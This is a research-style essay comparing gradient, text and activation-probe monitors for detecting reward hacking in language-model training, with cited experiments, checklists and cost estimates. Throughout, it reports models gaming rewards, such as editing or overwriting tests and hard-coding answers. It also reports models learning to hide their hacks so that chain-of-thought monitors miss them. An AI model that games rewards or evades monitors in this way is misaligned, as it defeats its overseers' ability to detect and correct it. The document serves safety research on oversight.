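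The control was fluency, measured as the average log-probability the model gives to each token of a response. On seed 2, fluency had an AUROC of 0.724. Gradient size reached 0.721, and two scores based on gradient direction reached 0.669 and 0.652. At all three checkpoints, fluency predicted the behaviour at least as well as every gradient score computed on the same responses.

Fluency predicts the behaviour because the behaviour has become normal. Once nine responses in ten contain the word, the model tends to assign a low probability to a response without it. Fluency was least accurate at the checkpoint where the word was least common, which fits this explanation. Reward hacking could produce the same pattern, since 92% of the maths responses in GRIFT's tests were hacks by step 20.

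The relationship could also be reversed early in training, when hacks are still rare. Some hacks are fluent because the reward favors likely text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a model extra reward for such text. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91 and the answers became long and repetitive. A fluency control should therefore test for a difference in either direction.

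Normalising a gradient does not remove the effect of fluency. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show why with an identity for a single token of probability $p$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A token's gradient includes the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.5 for one with probability 0.5. If the other terms are similar in size, the less likely token counts 50 times as much in the response's gradient. Dividing the total gradient by its norm doesn't change that ratio, so fluency affects the gradient's direction as well as its size. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, measured gradients while training a 7B Qwen model with GRPO and found that the size of a token's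 gradient was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

Answer format is another confound that normalisation does not remove. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five question sets in seven formats, such as true/false, multiple choice and JSON. Different question sets with the same answer format had an average cosine near 0.4, after a correction for noise, while the same questions in different kinds of format had a cosine near 0. If hacks tend to end with a bare answer and honest responses with a full explanation, a gradient monitor could separate them by format alone.

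### A few tokens in a long response

On all three seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens matched a target built from real responses, but whole-response gradients gave no consistent signal. "QZXBT" makes up only a small part of a response, so the other tokens dilute its gradient.

The signal from a hack can fade quickly as the response gets longer. For a rough estimate, suppose that each token contributes a gradient of the same size in an unrelated direction, and that only one token is part of the hack. The cosine between that token's gradient and the total is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a response of $n$ tokens, or 0.10 for 100 tokens and 0.03 for 1,000. GRIFT's random projection alone adds an error of about 0.03. The hack is even harder to find when the model gives that token a high probability $p$, because the factor $1-p$ shrinks the token's gradient.

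Yu and colleagues found the same dilution when they fine-tuned a 4B Qwen model on invented facts and used gradients to look for the documents that had taught it each fact. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and as many irrelevant documents as relevant ones in total, a simple gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%. Removing the factor $1-p$ instead raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

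Those changes are worth trying in a hack monitor, but the experiment used single-token answers, and the evidence was concentrated in a few words. On a second benchmark, removing $1-p$ still helped considerably, but selecting the top tokens made little difference. If a hack influences a whole derivation, the evidence for it may not be concentrated in ten tokens.

### Results that change between runs

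To test whether gradient direction contained any information beyond fluency, Nautiyal took two versions of the same sentence, one with "QZXBT" and one with a neutral word, and used the difference between their gradients as the new target. He then removed the part of each score that a linear fit to fluency could explain.

| AUROC after controlling for fluency | Direction (95% interval) | Size (95% interval) | Direction, fresh sample |
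|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed 0 | 0.486 (0.42–0.57) | 0.726 (0.66–0.79) | 0.446 |
| Seed 1 | 0.624 (0.55–0.70) | 0.524 (0.43–0.62) | 0.526 |
| Seed 2 | 0.629 (0.57–0.69) | 0.737 (0.68–0.79) | not reported |

On seed 0 alone, direction looks useless, but on seed 1 alone it seems to work and size doesn't. The last column comes from generating new responses with the same trained models. On seed 1, the new responses were enough to reverse the conclusion, because the interval around 0.526 includes 0.5. The five direction scores average 0.54, so there may be a weak signal, but not one that a developer could rely on.

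The intervals didn't reflect this because they cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of responses in one sample, not the variation between samples or between training runs. The runs varied widely, with the final models using the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

Researchers had seen similar instability outside reinforcement learning. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that random initialisation and batch composition often had more effect than any single training example. *f-INE* (2025) reports large changes in an image's estimated influence after swapping the order of two training images.

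Gradient methods also add their own randomness, for instance through random projections. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), researchers commonly average several independent runs of a method to reduce this noise. Averaging over projections would make GRIFT's fingerprints steadier but would not show whether the result holds for another training run.

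### Which problems apply to GRIFT

GRIFT avoids the form of the size confound that BehaviorTrace found, because it computes a gradient for each response instead of each step, leaves out the advantage and normalises the result. In its maths and coding tests, the hacks and honest responses also come from prompts with the same kind of leak, so the presence of a hint can't distinguish them.

On maths, Wang, Pham and colleagues measured average gradient sizes of 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for honest responses at step 5, then 0.27 and 0.22 at step 10. The gap at step 10 is just over half the reported spread of 0.09. If that spread is a standard deviation and the sizes follow a bell curve, ranking responses by size alone would give an AUROC of about 0.65 at step 10. Normalisation removes the difference in size, but whatever made the hacks' gradients larger could also have changed their direction.

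The most important gap in the GRIFT paper is that it reports no control for fluency. If hacks differ from honest responses in fluency, in either direction, a split by fluency would look like successful detection, because GPT-5.3 labels the two groups after K-means has formed them. The control would need almost no extra compute, since GRIFT already calculates every token's log-probability when it computes the gradient.

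Fluency probably does not explain GRIFT's early maths results the way it explains BehaviorTrace's, since fewer than a third of the responses were hacks at step 5. The code results are more worrying because a model can easily predict a program it is copying from the prompt, so copied solutions may be unusually fluent from the start.

Dilution could also affect GRIFT, because GRIFT adds up the gradients of every token in a response. Dilution should matter less for a copied program, where most of the response is part of the hack, than for a derivation that switches to the leaked answer in its last line.

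Wang, Pham and colleagues repeated the clustering with four random seeds, and the share of honest responses in each group had a standard deviation of at most 5.8 percentage points. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the clustering is stable, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

BehaviorTrace's negative results don't show that GRIFT fails. They come from one small model and one planted word, which a text search could find. Most of the scores also compare gradients with a target instead of clustering them. A reward hack may change much more of a response than a single word. The size and fluency controls still apply, because they need only the responses, their labels and the model.

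### Checks before trusting a gradient monitor

Most of these checks adapt Nautiyal's list to hack detection, and the format check follows from the work of Kim and colleagues. The last check tests whether the flagged responses cause the hacking. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) ran a test of this kind on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with some harmful requests when they ended with a harmless formatting instruction. They ranked the training data by the model's activations, removed the top 30,000 of 378,341 examples and retrained, which reduced the behaviour by 63%. Removing examples chosen by a gradient method or a language-model judge worked less well.

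The fluency check needs plenty of data. Developers can pair each hack with an honest response of nearly the same average log-probability, then count how often the monitor scores the hack higher. With 100 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a result of 60% could be chance. With 400 pairs, it is about 5 points. Developers should choose the pass mark before they see the results.

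| Check | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Calculate the chance score and the best possible score for the test | The two are so close that even a perfect monitor could not stand out |
| Confirm that the gradient covers the weights and tokens involved in a known hack | Any of them are missing |
| Rank the responses by gradient size alone | Size separates hacks from honest responses as well as the monitor does |
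| Rank the responses by average log-probability, in both directions | Fluency does as well as the monitor |
| Compare hacks with honest responses of equal fluency | The monitor's 95% interval includes chance |
| Compare hacks with honest responses of the same format and similar length | The monitor's 95% interval includes chance |
| If the monitor uses a target, compare it with the hack tokens in real responses | The cosine is not clearly above zero |
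| Repeat the test on at least three training runs, with two or more fresh samples from each | The verdict changes between runs or samples |
| Remove the flagged responses, retrain and measure hacking with a separate test | Hacking falls no further than after removing the same number at random |

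## Overlap, cost and how to combine the monitors

A gradient monitor is worth adding to a text monitor only if it catches hacks that the text monitor misses. Separate recall figures can't show this, since two monitors that each catch 60% of hacks might catch the same 60% or, between them, every hack. Measuring the overlap requires running both monitors on the same rollouts and counting the hacks caught by both, by each alone and by neither. No published study appears to have done this for a gradient monitor. GRIFT's paper reports separate scores for GRIFT, TRACE and the CoT monitor, but not how many of the same hacks they catch.

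An invented case shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Suppose that 10,000 rollouts contain 200 hacks. A text monitor has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 2%, and a gradient monitor has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 10%. The same recall figures are compatible with very different tables:

| Hacks | Least possible overlap | Independent errors | Text catches a subset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caught by both | 60 | 84 | 120 |
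| Text only | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| Gradient only | 80 | 56 | 20 |
| Neither | 0 | 24 | 60 |
| Caught by at least one | 200 | 176 | 140 |

The text monitor alone also flags 196 honest rollouts. If the false alarms are independent too, flagging on either monitor raises that to about 1,156. A reviewer would then read about 17 extra false alarms for each extra hack caught, or 48 if the text monitor's catches are a subset of the gradient monitor's.

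Lowering the first monitor's threshold is an alternative to adding a second monitor, and it takes less compute. Flagging on either monitor gives an FPR of about 12% here. If the text monitor alone could catch more than 88% of hacks at that FPR, the gradient monitor would add nothing, even if the two monitors' errors were independent.

### A measured overlap

Belenky and colleagues made this kind of measurement for two text monitors, the encoder that reads reasoning and actions and the one trained on actions alone. They ran both on 500 test transcripts, 167 of which were hacks. They report the totals and the number caught by at least one encoder, and the other cells can be found by subtraction.

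| | Actions-only encoder catches | Actions-only encoder misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning encoder catches | 67 | 76 | 143 |
| Reasoning encoder misses | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Total | 74 | 93 | 167 |

Accepting a flag from either encoder raised recall from 86% to 90%, but it also added 43 false alarms among the 333 honest transcripts (13%). Belenky and colleagues conclude that the reasoning encoder already captures almost all the evidence in the actions.

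The table shows the actions-only encoder in a slightly better light than that. If the two encoders' errors were independent, it would have caught about 11 of the 24 hacks that the reasoning encoder missed. It caught 7, and the difference could be due to chance. The gain was small mainly because there were only 24 hacks left to find. However, all seven catches were close to the threshold, so a slightly stricter setting would have missed them.

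The number of false alarms added per extra hack caught also depends on how common hacks are. A third of these transcripts were hacks, and the second encoder added about six false alarms for each extra hack it caught. At the 2% hack rate of the invented case, the same error rates would add about 150.

### Internal and text detectors on the same hacks

The closest evidence on monitors that read a model's internals comes from activation probes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve programming problems in up to three turns. The model could edit the test file in one version, but in the other it could cheat only in the solution, for example by printing the expected outputs.

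The comparison covered a probe on the model's activations as it writes, a classifier that uses 22 simple features of the final files, and a prompted Qwen3-8B that reads those files. The features include whether test cases have disappeared and whether expected outputs appear in the code.

| Recall at 1% FPR | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests, passing solutions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
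| Activation probe | 92% | 71% | 100% |
| File features | 75% | 93% | 88% |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 68% | 6% | 99% |
| Activations plus file features | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The file features caught many edited tests that the probe missed, and the probe caught some hard-coded answers that the file features missed. The combined detector standardises the scores of three activation probes and the file classifier, adds them and applies a single threshold. This kept the FPR at 1%, whereas flagging whenever any detector fires would have raised it. The file features had an advantage, because the GPT-5.4 judge that labelled the hacks was given some of the same information about changes to the tests.

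Most of these hacks came from prompts that told the model to pass "by any means necessary". When Jiang and colleagues removed that instruction, hacks on problems with read-only tests fell from about 22% of attempts to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). Detectors that read the model's activations caught 70–87% of those 37 with their thresholds unchanged. On problems with editable tests, the hack rate barely changed, and the detectors caught 76–96% of hacks while flagging 1.5–3.0% of honest attempts.

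Hacks that a model learns through reinforcement learning may also differ. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, cite work by Li and colleagues showing that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss them. Zhou and Tao tested a Llama model that had learned during training to hard-code the answer to a visible test case. On 256 of its rollouts, half of them hacks, an activation probe had an AUROC of 0.775. Two methods that cut the reasoning short, as TRACE does, scored 0.751 and 0.732. A text judge scored 0.505, which is no better than guessing.

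That result is weaker evidence for reading internals than it looks. The judge had the visible test and the code, which were enough to spot a hard-coded answer, and the prompted Qwen3-8B caught 99% of similar hacks in the *HACKTRACE* experiment. The probe had also trained on rollouts from the same set, while the judge had not. The failure probably has more to do with this judge and its prompt than with text monitors in general. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found probes about as accurate as medium-sized language-model monitors while using much less compute, but it leaves open whether any dangerous states are detectable only from a model's internals.

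Research on harmful fine-tuning data comes closer to gradients. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked training examples by a gradient-based estimate of their influence on misalignment. The ranking correlated somewhat with rubric scores for how wrong and how assertive each example was, but filtering by influence worked better than filtering by the rubric, so the two signals overlap only partly. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) describes another experiment, in which removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment about as much as removing those that a safety classifier flagged, though the two methods may have removed different examples.

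*LoRIF* (2026) looked for harmful training examples that gradients find and a similarity search misses. In one example, the prompt requested a hateful monologue disguised as fiction, and the reply added a disclaimer and then complied. A safety judge could easily flag that text, so the example shows a gap in similarity search, not in text monitoring.

### Which hacks each monitor has faced

| Kind of hack | Text monitors | Gradient monitors |
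|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer or program | Tested; mid-sized judges did badly | Tested |
| Lucky guess with invented reasoning | Tested | Tested |
| Overwritten or edited tests | Tested; capable judges and file checks did well | Not tested |
| A few bad actions in a long agent run | Tested; results depend heavily on the reasoning | Not tested; likely to be weak |

Leaked answers are the most likely source of hacks that only a gradient monitor catches, because a model can write out a derivation without mentioning the leak. On maths, GRIFT's F1 was 0.77 at the first checkpoint, while TRACE and the CoT monitor reached at most 0.53 and 0.43 in the early steps. A better judge might not close that gap. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average g-mean² by only 0.09 on one measure and 0.12 on another.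 The stronger monitor caught no more hacks when the exploit was a grader's bias about model identity, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias. There is less reason to expect a gap between gradient and text monitors on leaked programs, since GPT-5.3 nearly reproduced GRIFT's split from the text of the clearest responses.

GRIFT's tests can't show whether the gradient monitor catches lucky guesses that the other monitors miss, because GPT-5 labelled those responses by reading them. A fair test would need labels obtained another way, such as by asking the model the same question many times with the options shuffled.

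A gradient monitor might well detect overwritten tests, but it would add little. Comparing the test file before and after the rollout takes almost no compute, and file features alone caught 93% of the hacks on editable tests, so the gradient monitor would only help by catching the remaining 7%.

Long agent runs are probably the hardest case for gradient monitors. A Terminal-Wrench transcript has around 10,000 tokens, while GRIFT's logic experiments limited responses to 3,072. Nautiyal found that a gradient taken over a whole response dilutes the contribution of a few tokens. Computing a fingerprint for each action instead of the whole run might help, though nobody has tested this on reward hacks. Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at a time from hacking transcripts and measured how their encoder's score changed. About 54% of the total change came from the first fifth of the run, so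 early actions may be the ones to check first.

### Running time and compute

Wang, Pham and colleagues give three running times for GRIFT on the logic puzzles: 2.82 minutes with adapters on five layers, 10.20 minutes with adapters on every layer, and 120 minutes with the full gradient. The paper describes these times inconsistently. According to the caption, they are averages per sample and the "full-layer" setting takes about 10 minutes, which matches the time for adapters on every layer, not the row labelled "Full". The speed-up given in the main text, 3.6-fold over using all the model's parameters, is the ratio of 10.20 to 2.82. The ratio for the full gradient is 43.

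The stated unit, "per sample", is also hard to believe. At 2.82 minutes each, the 230 test puzzles would take almost 11 hours, and computing the full gradient would take 19 days. If 2.82 minutes is the time for all 230, each response takes about 0.7 seconds, which is reasonable for a 4-billion-parameter model on a modern GPU. Anyone planning to use GRIFT can get a more reliable figure by timing it on their own rollouts.

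A rough count of operations allows a more general comparison. Running a model with $N$ parameters forwards takes about $2N$ operations per token. Sending the error signal back takes about another $2N$. Ordinary training needs a further $2N$ to calculate gradients for the weights, but adapters avoid nearly all of that because the original weights stay frozen. A judge with $M$ parameters only has to read the response, which takes about $2M$ per token. The ratio of judge to gradient cost is therefore

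$$\frac{2M}{4N} = \frac{M}{2N}$$

| Policy | Judge | Gradient, operations per token | Judge, operations per token | Cheaper |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3 billion | 72 billion | 12 billion | 144 billion | Gradient, 12 to 1 |
| 400 billion | 30 billion | 1,600 billion | 60 billion | Text, 27 to 1 |

(The policy is the model in training. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, $N$ and $M$ count only the weights in use.)

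Gradient and text monitoring take equal compute when the judge is twice the size of the policy. GRIFT's experiments used policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters and judges of 32 and 72 billion, so gradient monitoring should have taken less. Text monitoring would take less for a frontier developer that monitors its largest model with a smaller one. The estimate leaves out the tokens that the judge writes, which add to the compute for text monitoring, and the layer selection and random projection, which add to the compute for gradient monitoring. Reusing the backward pass from training doesn't help much, because it normally adds the gradients of many rollouts together, and GRIFT needs them separately.

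The difference is less dramatic in actual prices. Xiao and Aranguri ranked 378,341 pairs of responses from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The gradient method took 128 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $320, while the language-model judge cost $500. An activation probe took 12 hours and cost $30. The *HACKTRACE* probe takes even less time to run because it reuses activations from when the model wrote its response. It adds about 3 milliseconds per rollout, compared with 36 for the prompted Qwen3-8B.

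In an audit, people's time can easily cost more than the monitors. Belenky and colleagues estimate that a strong judge can read a 10,000-token transcript for about one cent, so judging 10,000 transcripts would cost about $100. In the invented case, if the monitors' errors are independent, flagging every transcript that either monitor flags produces 1,332 flags. Checking them at five minutes each takes 111 hours, compared with 26 hours for the 316 flags from the text monitor alone.

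### Access, labels and checking a flag

Only someone with access to the model's weights can choose between the monitors, and the choice also depends on how much labelling each one needs. A prompted judge needs honest responses to set its threshold, but no labelled hacks. GRIFT requires someone to read 32 responses at every checkpoint it monitors. The *HACKTRACE* detectors were trained on 133,009 labelled rollouts, including 26,329 hacks.

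Text monitors also make flags easier to check. A judge can quote the suspicious line for a person to assess. The judge's explanation may be wrong, as with Kezendirane's small Llama monitor, but the person can discover that from the transcript. A GRIFT flag comes with a distance between vectors of 1,024 numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Similarly, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* used gradients to identify influential examples but could not determine what made them influential.

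Gradient flags are hardest to check for implicit hacks, where reading the response may not show whether the model hacked. If there is a known hint, the reviewer can run the counterfactual hint test. Without one, the reviewer may be unable to confirm or dismiss the flag with confidence.

### Three ways to combine them

Flagging a rollout when either monitor flags it makes sense if a missed hack does much more harm than a false alarm and measurement has shown that the monitors miss different hacks. An audit of a few hundred rollouts before a release could be such a case. If both monitors produce scores, it is usually better to add the standardised scores and set one threshold using honest responses than to flag on either one, because this controls the false positive rate.

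The opposite approach is to act only when both monitors flag a rollout. If their errors are independent, this gives 84 catches and about 20 false alarms in the invented case, so roughly four in five flags are correct. That suits automatic actions with no human check. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends flagging on either monitor when their misses differ, and requiring both when their false alarms differ. Its experiment barely tests this advice, because it combined an internal monitor with a hand-written rule that already made no errors, so no combination could have done better than the rule alone.

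Running a cheap monitor first saves money when there are too many rollouts to judge them all with a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version in which the cheap monitor clears anything that scores below a lower threshold, flags anything above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text rules served as the first monitor and settled 74% of an agent's steps, which cut the cost of the language-model judge by 74%. The share sent to the judge stayed between 25% and 27% as the proportion of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%.

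With a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 72-billion-parameter judge, the gradient monitor would run first. In the invented case, computing every gradient and sending only the 1,120 flagged rollouts to the judge would take about a fifth of the compute needed to judge everything. But if the judge makes the final decision, the system catches only the hacks that both monitors flag. If their errors are independent, that is 84 hacks, compared with 120 for the judge alone. Lowering the gradient monitor's threshold recovers some of the missed hacks but uses more compute.

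A judge is also the wrong second stage for implicit hacks, because it would clear many of the rollouts that the gradient monitor is meant to catch. The counterfactual hint test is better. For a 400-billion-parameter policy, the text monitor would run first, and the developer would compute gradients only for the rollouts it scores as doubtful.

The remaining arrangement uses gradient clusters to choose what people read. The aim is to discover an unknown loophole, so one clear example may be enough, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. In the invented case, the text monitor passed 9,684 rollouts, including 80 hacks. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 32 of them. Choosing at random gives a 23% chance of seeing at least one hack. Choosing at random from those that the gradient monitor flagged raises the chance to 84% if the two monitors' errors are independent, or 48% if the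 text monitor's catches are a subset of the gradient monitor's. Once the reviewer has confirmed a hack, its gradient can be the target for ranking the other rollouts, as in SimpleLoRIF.

This arrangement suits a new training environment whose flaws nobody knows yet, and it requires the least from the gradient monitor. It still relies on clustering to separate rare hacks. The lowest share of hacks in GRIFT's published test data was about 18%, and K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so hacks that make up only 2% of responses might not form their own cluster. Reviewers should also sample from the whole flagged cluster, because the responses nearest its centre could all show the most common hack.

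## What happens when training pushes against a text monitor

If a monitor's flag lowers the model's reward, the average reward can recover during training in two ways. The model can solve more problems honestly, or it can produce more hacks that the monitor misses. The update reinforces both because it strengthens whatever scored above the rest of its group.

### When an honest attempt pays better

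Wong and colleagues work out which behaviour should win in their coding environment, where compiling earns 0.5, passing the tests earns 3.0 and a flag costs 3.0. Take a monitor that judges 90% of hacks and 90% of honest attempts correctly. A working hack earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times in ten, so on average it is worth

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8$$

When hacking typically took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a false alarm on one attempt in ten, an honest attempt is worth

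$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25$$

Honest work pays better here. The same reasoning works for any monitor. Let $C$ be the reward for passing, $P$ the penalty, $s$ the success rate of honest attempts, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The reward for compiling cancels out, and honest work pays better on average if

$$P\,(r - f) > C\,(1 - s)$$

If the penalty equals the reward for passing, an honest attempt is worth more than a hack only when the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate exceeds the share of honest attempts that fail. The 90% monitor meets this condition, with a difference of 0.80 and a failure share of 0.65. A 70% monitor has a difference of only 0.40, so a hack would be worth 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. If the penalty were halved, a hack would be worth more even under a perfect monitor, at 2.0 compared with 1.55 for an honest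 attempt.

Averages also hide what happens on the hardest problems. If the model never solves a problem honestly, $s$ is zero. With $P = C$, even a perfect monitor then only reduces the reward for hacking to that of failing, and under any weaker monitor hacking still earns more on average than failing.

All of this assumes that recall stays fixed during training, which is true if the monitor's errors are random, because then no style of hack is more likely to escape detection than another. A real monitor tends to make mistakes on the same kinds of response, so training can shift the model towards hacks that the monitor misses. If recall on the model's hacks fell from 90% to 50%, a hack would be worth 2.0 instead of 0.8, and the incentive would reverse.

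### OpenAI's coding agent

Baker and colleagues ran the experiment that made this problem well known. They trained an agent, less capable than OpenAI's best at the time, to repair small codebases until all the unit tests passed. They told it in the prompt not to edit the tests but did not block it from doing so. They could then detect cheating without a monitor by restoring the original tests and checking whether the solution still passed.

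In the baseline run, the reward depended only on the tests. The agent cheated more and more, and said so in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of the cheating. In the other run, the agent had to pass the tests without triggering that monitor. This agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

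Baker and colleagues compared an agent trained against the monitor with a baseline agent by sampling up to 32 solutions to each problem and keeping the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor gave more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the baseline agent's stayed low. By the midpoint, the baseline agent often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 tries, which is much safer than cheating that the monitor accepts, because a developer can see the failure.

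The setup made obfuscation easier than it might be elsewhere, because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions. The researchers acknowledge that a monitor that could see them would have caught hacks this simple. They expect complicated hacks to be harder to carry out without written planning, at least for the models of that time.

### Obfuscation with no monitor in the reward

A model's reasoning can stop revealing its hacks even if nobody penalises the reasoning. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with known flaws. In the coding task, the model sees two of the three unit tests and can write code that passes only those two. In the maths task, the checker accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. The third task is to translate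 mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward checks only that the result compiles, so a meaningless statement that compiles gets full marks.

Another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model classified each response as a hack or not, based on the prompt and the reasoning. The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps. The "information reward" is a remedy explained below.

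| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Hacks | Genuine successes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | Task only | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Coding | Task and monitor | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Coding | Task, monitor and information reward | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Maths | Task only | 32% | 99% | 1% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Maths | Task, monitor and information reward | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Lean | Task only | 16% | 85% | 14% |
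| Lean | Task and monitor | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and information reward | 51% | 26% | 23% |

On coding, the result resembles OpenAI's. Hacking fell for about 400 steps after the monitor was added to the reward, then returned in a form the monitor couldn't detect. The monitor's final accuracy was 28%, the same as if it had flagged nothing, since 28% of the responses were not hacks.

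On maths and Lean, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even with the task reward alone. Almost every maths response was a hack by the end, so accuracy there nearly equals recall, which was about 32% without the monitor in the reward and at most 7% with it. On Lean, accuracy fell from 16% without the monitor in the reward to 1% with it, but this is harder to interpret because most of the fall reflects an increase in hacking. A monitor that flagged nothing would have been right on 15% of responses in the task-only runs and 2% in the runs that included the monitor. The monitor may therefore have been missing nearly every hack even when its verdicts did not affect the reward. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave almost the same results on Lean.

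These experiments are weak evidence of how often hacking would start by itself, because the researchers had fine-tuned the coding model on examples of test hacking and their maths prompt hinted at the loophole. But they show that a developer can't preserve a CoT monitor just by leaving it out of the reward. Penalising only the outputs doesn't guarantee that the monitor will keep working either. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Tao, found that such penalties can also obfuscate the reasoning, including on tasks outside the training set.

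### Rewarding informative reasoning

The remedy that Anwar and colleagues propose is to reward reasoning that helps predict the output. For a prompt $x$, GRPO already samples a group of $K$ responses, each with reasoning $z_k$ and an output $o_k$. The score for response $i$ is

$$\hat{I}_i = \log p_\theta(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)$$

This score compares the probability of the output after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning of every response in the group. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the output is equally likely after any of the reasoning, the score is zero. The full method divides the score by the length of the output, then scales and caps it before adding it to the reward. The method doesn't need labelled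 examples of hacks.

On coding and maths, this reward kept the monitor accurate and hacking rare, even though the monitor was still part of the reward. It worked less well on Lean, where a quarter of the responses were still hacks and the monitor was correct about half the time. In theory, reasoning that only the model can interpret would also earn the reward, because the score uses the model's own probabilities.

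*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a similar objective could repair a model that had already learned to obfuscate. The initial coding model hacked on 86% of its responses, and a CoT monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. Further training used the objective along with a limit on how much the outputs following a given piece of reasoning could change. The model then hacked on 27% of responses, and the monitor caught only 37% of those hacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. Genuine solutions rose from 11% to 49% of responses. Without the limit, hacking fell to 11%, but the monitor still caught only 55% of hacks, its false positive rate was 20%, and only 21% of responses solved the problem. About two-thirds of responses failed even the visible tests, so much of the drop in hacking came from the model becoming worse at the task.

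### Judges and probes over ten seeds

Wong and colleagues removed the chain of thought, so their monitors could use only Qwen3-4B's outputs or internal activations. They ran every experiment ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. Each coding run lasted 400 steps and counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions or if the model's success rate fell below half its starting level.

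The first judge was Qwen3 235B, with a prompt that described the environment and reward hacking in general but not the loophole. The researchers trained the first activation probe on unrelated examples of deceptive text. When either one supplied the penalty, most runs still ended in hacking. Compared with before training, the model solved slightly more problems with the judge's penalty and slightly fewer with the probe's. In both cases, it solved far fewer than when the researchers removed the loophole.

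A judge's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to the results of training against it. On the same 1,577 stored responses, the judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 both had a recall of 67%, with false positive rates of 3.5% and 4.2% respectively. Yet models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though the comparison covers only four judges. Letting a judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 and hurt GLM 5.1.

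Under the condition derived earlier, honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the judge's recall minus its false positive rate reaches 0.65. The Qwen3 judge scored 0.64, so even a small loss of recall would have further increased the advantage of hacking. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs.

Wong and colleagues then gave responses from those runs to three judges that had played no part in training. Accuracy fell for these judges too, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The 95% intervals are wide, but all exclude zero. A developer who audited the model with one of these new judges would have met much the same weaknesses, though stronger judges or better prompts might share fewer of them.

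The simulated monitors described earlier support the same point. Their errors were random, which left nothing to exploit, and they matched or beat the real monitors. The reward calculation predicts this result for the 90% monitor. Hacking should earn more reward under a 70% monitor, so that monitor compared well mostly because the real ones held up so badly.

### What a penalty does to an activation probe

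An activation probe can lose accuracy in two ways. The model may produce more of the hacks that the probe has always missed, or its activations may change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. Wong and colleagues separated these effects by running each response through the original model and the trained one and comparing the probe's scores. In every run with a probe penalty, the hacks that the probe already missed became more common first, and the activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant. The penalty was simply subtracted from the reward, so a model's activations can move away from a probe even if training never uses the probe's gradient.

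A more specialised probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs, did better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the same seeds, it prevented hacking entirely and the activations didn't shift. On new seeds it still suppressed hacking well, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the general probe.

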